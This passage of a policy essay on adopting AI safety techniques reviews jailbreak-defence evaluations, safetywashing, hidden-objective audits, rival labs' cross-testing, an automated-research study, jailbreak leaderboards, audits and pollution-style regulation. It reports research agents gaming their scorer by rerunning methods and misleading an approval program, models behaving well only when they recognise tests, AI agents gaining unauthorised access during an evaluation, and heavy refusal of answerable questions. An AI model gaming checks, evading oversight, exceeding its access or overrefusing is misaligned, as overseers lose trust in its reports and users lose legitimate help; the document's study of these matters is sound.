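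Defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario, including some where an automated attack had failed.

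Of these 21 defences, 19 failed at least partly, although all had done well in their own authors' tests. For a new defence of this kind, 10% may therefore be a more realistic starting estimate than 20% that it works. The defence would then need two independent passes to reach even odds.

Other techniques could do better than that record suggests. Nasr and colleagues used plenty of computing power, didn't pick the defences at random, and tested each one alone, whereas a developer can combine several. Defence is also unusually hard because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender must show that there is none. A technique that reduces accidental mistakes doesn't have an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

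Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust. A tester can only try hard to break it and fail, so a pass is only as convincing as the effort behind it. By this standard, the thousands of hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's filters for prize money are much better evidence than a high score against a list of old jailbreaks.

They also want human testers to know the details of the defence, since a real attacker may learn them. If a developer wants to keep the details secret, as Anthropic did with its filters, a reasonable compromise is to share them in confidence with selected outside testers, but then everyone else has to trust those testers.

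### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

A safety test can mislead when more capable models do better on it, whether or not they are safer. Presenting gains in capability as gains in safety is called safetywashing. To see how easily this could happen, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave 26 chat models a capability score that combined 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge. It then compared the models' ranking on this score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

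A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. A negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
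| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 82%. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. The individual figures come from models that are now old, and newer ones could give different results.

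A laboratory could train a larger model, apply a worthless safety technique to it, and accurately report a higher TruthfulQA score. Comparing the same model with and without the technique avoids this problem. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making this comparison once a benchmark becomes popular, and would prefer benchmarks that don't reward capability.

Calibration shows how much the choice of measure matters. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

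Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, while another is right 90% of the time but assigns 100% confidence. The first is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. The second is overconfident but has a better (lower) score of 0.10, because Brier scores also depend on accuracy. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 96% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration error alone.

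A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful for testing a technique. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing different calibration methods on one model. The score misleads when someone compares models of different ability and credits the difference in scores to safety work.

### Repeating the experiment

A developer that compares its own model with and without the technique avoids safetywashing and learns whether the technique suits its systems. But a developer replicating a result can repeat the discoverer's mistakes. When Nasr and colleagues rebuilt two of the defences and ran a benchmark's fixed attacks against them, as few as 1% of the attacks succeeded. Stronger attacks then succeeded more than 95% of the time, so a developer that had run only the fixed attacks would have wrongly concluded that the defences worked.

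Private replication can also lead developers to reject a technique that works. Suppose five developers independently run the test from the earlier example, and each adopts the technique only if its own test passes. A good technique passes all five tests only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. In the other 41% of cases, at least one developer doesn't adopt it, which under the minimum rule leaves everyone exposed.

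Sharing the results would solve most of this problem. If four independent tests pass and one fails, the chance that the technique works is 74% based on all five results, compared with 43% based on a developer's own pass alone. So developers benefit from publishing their replications, including the failed ones, even if they have no technique of their own to promote.

### Testing the testers

To use Bayes' rule, a developer needs to know how often a test gives the wrong answer. One way to find out is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether testers find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

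Estimating error rates would require many such models, along with some with no planted flaw. A method as accurate as the test in the earlier example would miss the flaw in three out of ten flawed models and raise a false alarm about one in ten sound ones. Small trials can't measure these rates precisely. Auditors who miss one flaw in five on average would catch every flaw in a set of ten about 11% of the time.

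The same approach can test a safety technique. Researchers could plant a flaw in a model, apply the technique, and check whether the flaw is gone. But a planted flaw may be easier to find or remove than one that developed by itself, so these exercises could understate error rates.

### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. In Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often too willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

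In its half of the evaluation, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models followed their system instructions well when a user's requests conflicted with them. The models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke false answers, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many mistakes but made them less useful.

A rival has a good reason to look for faults, so its approval is stronger evidence than a developer's approval of its own work. Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly believable because Anthropic gained nothing obvious from it. However, both companies knew they were about to publish findings about each other's models, which could have encouraged them to be gentle.

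Each company also tested scenarios that the other hadn't focused on. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's more unusual tests helped check whether OpenAI's models behaved well in situations it didn't normally prioritise. This makes it less likely that both companies' tests missed the same problems.

Both companies acknowledged weaknesses in the tests and warned against precise comparisons. One of OpenAI's tests used prompts that human testers had found by attacking OpenAI's models, so it may have missed other weaknesses in Claude. In another, Claude seemed worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. Anthropic used a Claude model to score all the models' behaviour, including Claude's, although it usually hid which model had produced the answers.

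This kind of exercise tests whole models, so it is hard to tell which technique produced a good result. To test one technique, a company would have to give its rival the same model with and without that technique. Even then, a good result wouldn't show that the company kept using it.

Common standards would make results from different companies easier to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or how they compare across models. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, including how often a model refuses harmless requests and how easily people can bypass its safeguards. They should report these results separately for each major way they offer the model, since its safeguards may differ between platforms.

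A good common test is close to a best-shot good, so each developer would rather another developer paid for it. If every developer tunes its safeguards to the same test, any flaw in the test will make all their results misleading in the same way. A common test therefore needs a part that developers can't see, and someone has to keep replacing that part.

### An experiment with automated researchers

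*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which Anthropic published in August 2026, combined several of these checks. The study used AI agents to look for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, power seeking, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks.

Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method and train the model with it for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result and posted it where the other agents could see it.

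Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. On each one, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap. The program then combined the shares from all $n$ benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the $n$th root. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third, its total was zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving on only one benchmark.

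For each failure, the researchers also held out a test that the agents couldn't access. The method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks also beat the original model on the held-out test for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over to new tests.

Chen and colleagues used held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to study further. That made the held-out test part of the selection, so they needed another test. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new situations and talks with the model under test, while an AI judge scores the tested model's behaviour. The chosen methods improved behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.

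Anthropic's claim that the models became no less capable needs some qualification, because scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the study's check because its tests were too small to distinguish such drops from chance. Chen and colleagues say their check could rule out a collapse in ability but couldn't show that ability was unchanged. If real, a 12-point loss would be a serious alignment tax.

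They also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research for ideas, and received 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Starting the agents from a human idea did not clearly change their results.

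But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it did, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The comparison mainly shows that agents can try far more methods than people can, with each agent costing about $4 an hour in computing, compared with $150 for a researcher.

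Some agents tried to cheat. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, which is the selective reporting problem described earlier. Others copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

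Claude models did the research, checked it for cheating, and acted as both auditor and judge in Petri. If they share a blind spot, several of these checks could miss the same problem. Replication by another company with its own models would add more evidence than repeating the same tests.

In a smaller trial closer to commercial practice, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model had a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent had been trying to improve that score, so the 65% doesn't come from a held-out test.

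If agents like these make discovery easy, good tests become more important. Suppose only 3 of 150 candidate methods work. The test from the Bayesian example would pass about 3 good methods and 44 bad ones, so a method that passed would have only a 6% chance of working. A laboratory that produces hundreds of candidates needs much stricter tests than one that produces five.

### What even good tests can miss

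A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see it misbehave in 2% of tests. If a new technique only raises the share of tests the model recognises to 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. The model still misbehaves in 10% of real situations, even though the measured rate has fallen by three quarters.

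A model can recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test, so held-out tests don't solve this problem. Repeated tests don't solve it either if they all look artificial in the same way. In their experiments on larger models and on Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly increased signs that the model recognised it was being tested. That is a sensible precaution, but it works only if researchers can detect this recognition.

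Other failures may appear only in more capable models. Chen and colleagues could study a failure only in models that already showed it clearly enough to measure. They point out that a failure may have no benchmark if it is new or was too minor to matter in weaker models. Still other failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days.

Testing for rare failures is expensive even when researchers know what to look for. If a model fails once in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If each task takes a day, one copy of the model would need 82 years. A developer could run thousands of copies at once, but it would have to pay for all of them.

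Tests on small models can't fully replace tests on large ones. Suppose 80% of techniques that work on small models also work on much larger ones, and techniques that fail on small models never work on large ones. A developer that is 87% sure a technique works on small models should be only about 70% sure that it works on a large one. More small-model tests can raise that figure to at most 80%.

Real-world use can reveal some of what tests miss. Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the models they tested had already been in public use for a while without major surprises. But this evidence is available only after release, and it reveals little about rare catastrophes. A new model may also have capabilities its predecessors lacked, so developers would need to retest even a well-established technique with each generation.

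## How adoption can be checked and how far it has gone

A developer that is convinced a technique works still doesn't know whether its competitors are using it. Under the minimum rule, it has to be fairly sure of both before it adopts the technique.

Suppose all five developers in the original game announce that they will adopt, but each thinks there is only a 60% chance that any given competitor is telling the truth. The chance that all four competitors are truthful is $0.6^4$, or about 13%. Adopting is then worth $0.13 \times 50 - 10 = -3.5$ on average, so no developer adopts.

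Now suppose an auditor always passes a developer that uses the technique, and catches 80% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a competitor that passes is truthful is $0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2)$, or 88%.

| Competitors that have passed an audit | Chance that all four adopt | Average gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | −3.5 |
| 1 | 19% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 28% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 41% | 10.6 |
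| 4 | 61% | 20.3 |

At least two audits must succeed to change the decision, but nobody needs to audit the other two competitors. The holdout whose adoption cost was 60 would still need a payment or the threat of a fine, and somebody would have to check that it had adopted.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone who buys access to a model can test how it behaves. This is the right way to check protections against misuse, because an attacker faces the same safeguards. But the buyer can't see how the developer trained the model, whether a refusal came from the training or from a filter, or what staff do with unreleased models. In July 2026 a large number of AI agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, an open-source platform, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The agents were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation, so no test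 of OpenAI's public products could have shown whether the company was containing them properly.

Even a model's public behaviour depends on its settings. Cisco tested 15 closed models with attacks that continue over several messages. The attacks succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in its default setting, and about half as often when the user switched on reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). None of the public benchmarks and model descriptions that Cisco reviewed mentioned such differences. A developer could therefore truthfully report a good result for one setting while its customers used another.

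### Evaluators inside the company

Checking training methods or internal use requires access that only the developer can give. In September 2026 Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories, and OpenAI promised to do something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

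Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove narrow kinds of information, but METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing the information.

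METR is the only evaluator with this much access so far, and Anthropic is setting up two lower levels. Evaluators at the middle level will see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The specialist reviewer therefore can't yet publish freely in the area where a single holdout matters most. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

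Anthropic compares the arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is generous because Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose their own evaluators, which some experts see as a threat to independence. Both companies had also sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR's final terms look much better, and it has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report.

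METR could confirm that Anthropic runs the filters it has published. That would be useful, but Anthropic's safeguards already did well in FAR.AI's test. A competitor that fears being the only one to pay for safeguards needs the same confirmation about the developers that did badly in that test.

### The White House accord

The White House accord covers more of the industry. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement to adopt four layers of controls and audits:

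- controls on models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which reviews the audits and makes the company act on them

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

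The accord includes Google and xAI, whose models failed FAR.AI's test, so competitors could learn more from these audits than from METR's work at Anthropic. But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls function properly. If each company writes its own standards, one with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The accord also covers only six developers. An attacker can still use models from Moonshot AI and other developers outside the accord if those models are capable enough.

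The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has powers that the accord lacks. It is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, which could reveal a good deal about the companies' internal practices. But an investigation into possible wrongdoing is a poor substitute for regular checks that reassure competitors.

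An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual audits starting in 2028. Anthropic's second filter design came only a year after its first, so a safeguard that is up to date at one audit could be obsolete by the next.

### Checks that rival countries could share

None of these arrangements would reassure American and Chinese developers about each other. But Bucknall and colleagues think verification is one of the areas where rivals can most easily cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union did so during the Cold War, and their joint work on nuclear verification methods helped them make progress on arms agreements.

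The Open Skies Treaty shows how a country can let a rival observe it while limiting what the rival sees. Members could fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory using standardised sensors. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed equipment, or provide its own aircraft instead.

An AI equivalent might let a foreign inspector confirm that a filter had checked every request sent to a model, without showing the inspector the requests or the model's weights. Each side would need to be sure the other hadn't hidden a backdoor in the inspection software, so developing the method jointly is easier than letting the other side install it. Even a perfect check on a company's servers would not cover copies of an open-weight model running elsewhere.

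### Four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the clearest comparison of how far misuse safeguards have spread. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical details that are dangerous in themselves, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

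The team then combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they started with eight requests from each domain. An attack that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those too, the team tried it on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

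On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the tester's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 2% and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published prices of $58 and $278 are for random search, so a skilled attacker with the same tools would probably pay much less. The previous Anthropic and OpenAI flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks, so the good results weren't confined to one release.

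Three automated graders had to agree before an answer counted as harmful. Timm and colleagues compared the graders with human judgements of 600 answers and found that the graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as harmful and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. At that rate, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the cutoff. So the graders' mistakes probably made Grok and Gemini look safer than they were. The miss rate for Claude and GPT models is harder to estimate because few attacks on them succeeded.

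A score of zero also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If three in every 1,000 random attacks worked on a model, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that by early August 2026 somebody had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, though these can be especially effective against well-defended models. It also tested only ordinary conversations through the developers' programming interfaces, so the results don't cover agents or consumer apps.

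FAR.AI, whose chief executive is Adam Gleave, tests unreleased models for many frontier developers. This work gives it useful experience, but also working relationships in the industry it ranks. It sent companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct factual errors.

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds can reliably get it to help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Several developers' deployed defences already stop the listed attacks, so a model that fails has safeguards behind those of its competitors, though a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. Developers can use any methods to meet the standard because it is based on results.

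FAR.AI intends to add new models as developers release them and to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. Google and xAI have released newer models since July, including Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7, so the $278 and $58 figures may be out of date.

### Do other rankings agree?

The top and bottom of FAR.AI's ranking have some independent support. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 entered the technology company F5's security index at the top and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom, according to F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026). In Cisco's earlier test, attacks over several messages succeeded 11% to 16% of the time against Claude models, nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, and 73% against Gemini 3 Pro.

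But Cisco's test also shows how much a ranking depends on the method. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly when attackers could send only one message, yet it had the lowest attack success rate of any model, about 8%, when they could keep trying. For more than half of the models, the rates in the two kinds of test differed by at least 15 percentage points.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions from 19 public benchmarks, reworded and placed in simulated working situations. A higher score means safer behaviour. The table shows these results alongside FAR.AI's and the grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose AI Safety Index rates companies using a panel of outside experts.

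| Developer | FAR.AI: cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Emmerson and colleagues: chemical, biological and nuclear | Emmerson and colleagues: cyber | Safety Index, summer 2026: risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over $14,200 | 85.7 | 73.3 | C+ |
| OpenAI | over $14,200 | 82.4 | 67.9 | C+ |
| Google | $278 | 60.9 | 52.3 | C+ |
| xAI | $58 | 65.4 | 71.2 | D− |

xAI came second of these four on cyber in Emmerson and colleagues' test, although cyber was Grok's weakest domain in FAR.AI's, where a universal jailbreak cost only $24 to find. The two results can both be right. A model may usually behave well when somebody rewords a dangerous question, and still give way to a deliberate jailbreak.

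In the Safety Index, Google gets the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that this grade means tests of uneven quality and little outside input. It covers how companies assess risk, and a company can do that about as well as its competitors while protecting its models much less. Since C+ is the best grade in this category, the companies' own reports are a weak basis for deciding whether to trust one another.

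An average score can hide a failure that an attacker could use. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in four versions and answers it in a fifth. Its average score is 80%, but an attacker who tries all five gets the answer. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only the worst result for each question, the scores of the 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points. Part of this drop may come from the rewording itself, because a human checker judged that only 83% of the changed questions still tested the same harm. Still, the worst result is closer to the right measure for misuse, for the same reason that the minimum is the right way to combine results across developers.

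### Tools against child sexual abuse images

Researchers are still improving the defences in chemistry and biology, but the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images of children as comparatively mature. For example, developers can filter abuse material out of training data and add watermarks or labels that record where an image came from, and websites can use software to detect abusive images. The Consensus identifies the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, too little adoption, and safeguards that users can remove.

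Several of these tools depend on many organisations using them in compatible ways. A website can't use watermarks to identify images from a generator that doesn't add them, and a label is useless if the website can't read it. A common format is therefore valuable even to developers that already want to help.

Research priorities still include reliable methods for removing a model's ability to turn ordinary photographs into nude images, especially methods that keep working after users modify an open-weight model. The claim that adoption is the main barrier rests on expert judgement rather than a survey of what developers use. But it comes from a document with more than 100 contributors, including people at several leading AI companies, who would have had reason to object if they thought the tools weren't ready.

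### Why known defences go unused

Differences in measurement can explain why xAI beats Google on one test and loses on another, but they don't account for the gap in FAR.AI's test, where the graders' errors mostly hid successful jailbreaks.

Cost is a better explanation for some developers than for others. The latest filters take little computing to run, but Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A small company might struggle to pay for that work. Google could clearly pay for it, but might still worry that a filter would refuse legitimate requests from paying customers.

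Google has said that disclosure programmes, through which outsiders report jailbreaks, aren't the right solution because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The history of the filters partly supports both sides. Good safeguards took a long time to develop, but Anthropic had deployed its filters by May 2025 and OpenAI its layered defences by July 2025, so Google had about a year to learn from them before FAR.AI's test.

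xAI has offered less of an explanation. Its bug-bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws, excludes problems with the model's behaviour and directs them to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Neither Google's statement nor xAI's silence is a response to the leaderboard itself, and both accounts come from people who are campaigning for better reporting channels.

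Developers' priorities seem to explain more of the pattern. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's tester found in biology fell from ten to zero, while the other four domains stayed about as weak or got worse. This suggests the developer can improve safeguards where it concentrates on them, although the change could have been a side effect of other training. Google's later Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, which threatens paying customers more directly than chemical weapons do.

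Fear of lawsuits may have the same effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help victims prove negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report can more easily claim that it didn't know about the problem. Audits would make that claim harder to defend, so a careless developer has another reason to avoid them.

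Even Anthropic applies different disclosure rules to similar problems. People who report chemical or biological jailbreaks through its bounty programme must sign a confidentiality agreement and need permission to discuss a flaw elsewhere, even after it is resolved. For cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, anyone can submit a report without such an agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected developers. Anthropic opened that channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains the difference.

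## Requiring the best available safety methods by law

Anthropic loosened its disclosure rules for cyber jailbreaks only after outside pressure, and a law could put steadier pressure on every developer that leaves known defences unused. A best-available-technology rule would require developers to match the protection that the best methods in use achieve, without having to name a particular filter. The required standard would rise as the best performers improve. Governments have used rules like this against industrial pollution for decades.

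### From the cleanest plants to all of them

In the two decades before 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants, as Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) recount in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*. The law required EPA to protect health with an ample margin of safety, which is hard for a substance that might cause cancer at any dose. In 1990 Congress told EPA to set standards for more than 100 pollutants, starting from the emissions of the cleanest plants, which it could measure.

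AI regulators are in much the same position as the EPA before 1990. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for regulating AI specifies in measurable terms how much risk is acceptable. But a regulator can see that one company's model is far easier to break than another's without knowing how much risk is acceptable.

EPA first collects emissions data, partly through questionnaires, and ranks the plants in each industry (EPA, 2015). It then averages the emissions of the best 12%, or of the best five plants if the industry has fewer than 30. The Clean Air Act (full text on govinfo) requires every existing plant to do at least as well as that average, and EPA can demand more after considering the cost. Existing plants get at most three years to comply, plus one more if they need it to install equipment. A new plant must match the best similar plant from the start. EPA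 must review the standard at least every eight years.

Suppose 20 factories make the same chemical. The best five release 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 grams of a pollutant per kilogram of product, and the others release at least 10. The best five average 4, so all 20 factories must get down to 4, including two of the best five. If EPA repeated the calculation after everyone had complied, the best five might be at 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, and the limit would fall to 3.4. Further rounds would bring it closer to 2 without anyone inventing anything. (EPA must consider new technology at each review, but the law doesn't explicitly tell it to recalculate the average.)

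Regulators and courts have disagreed about what "best" means. A federal appeals court decision on FindLaw describes how EPA once set limits for plants that burn hazardous waste. EPA identified the best 12% of plants, found which control technology the median plant in that group used, and based the limit on the worst plant using that technology. The court had rejected this approach because the limit has to reflect what the best plants achieve. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. Two developers can both truthfully report that they filter a model's inputs and outputs, even if one filter took a year of testing to build and the other misses most attacks.

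The European Union relies more on negotiation. Under *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), governments, companies and environmental groups exchange information and produce a reference document for each industry. Each document describes the techniques in use, the emissions they achieve, and any promising new ones. National authorities then base each plant's permit on the document's conclusions.

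BDI, the federation of German industry, reports that such a document typically takes five years from the start of work to adoption, and authorities then have four more years to update existing permits. At that pace, regulators who finished a document for AI in late 2026 would have started it in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Ranking AI developers

The American formula works badly for a very small industry. If there are only five frontier developers, the best five are all of them, including the worst, so the standard is just the industry average.

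Emmerson and colleagues scored nine developers on the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice for AI. Overall scores ranged from 73.5 for Anthropic to 17.9 for Mistral, and the top five averaged 62.2. Only Anthropic and OpenAI scored above that average, so the other seven would have to improve to reach it.

A regulator couldn't simply copy these scores into law. Emmerson and colleagues say that the scores don't measure legal compliance, and the ranking changes with the weight given to a model's capability. A weak model that answers anything may be less dangerous than a strong one that usually refuses, so a regulator would first have to decide how much weight to give capability.

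Developers replace their models every few months, so a regulator could also treat each release as a new plant and require its safeguards to match the best available. This suits misuse, where protection depends on the model with the weakest safeguards. But the top score in a noisy test is partly luck, and a developer with equally good safeguards could fail to match it. Averaging several of the top scores, or allowing a margin of error, would make the rule fairer.

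### Demanding what nobody has achieved

A best-available-technology rule can only spread safety methods that somebody already uses, while a technology-forcing rule gives companies a reason to pay for discovery by setting a target that nobody meets yet.

In 1970 Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers said they couldn't meet the deadline, and the EPA eventually gave them an extra year with weaker interim limits. Even so, most American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, which uses metals such as platinum to turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. After more delays, the full limit on hydrocarbons took effect in 1980 and the one on carbon monoxide in 1981. Congress relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides.

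The EPA estimates that new cars now emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did. Part of that reduction came from the catalytic converter, and part from later improvements to engines, fuels and electronic controls. The original deadline was unrealistic, but it got carmakers to install converters, which customers had little reason to pay for.

Converters also required a change in the oil industry, because lead in petrol ruins the catalyst. American cars emitted 200,000 tons of lead a year in the early 1970s, and the oil and lead industries had prevented limits on it for 50 years, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The EPA had to make filling stations sell unleaded petrol before the new cars could use their converters.

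A similar rule for AI might ban the release of very capable models until developers could show that the models weren't hiding goals of their own. But Congress could state its target for cars in grams per mile, and nobody has an equally good measure of hidden goals. The government might also decide not to enforce the rule. Suppose a developer would lose 100 if the government kept its model off the market, and research costing 30 has a 50% chance of finding the required technique. The research is worth 50 on average if enforcement is certain, but only 10 if the developer puts the chance of enforcement at one in five. In the second case, the developer will probably spend its money on lobbying instead.

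### A tugboat without a radio

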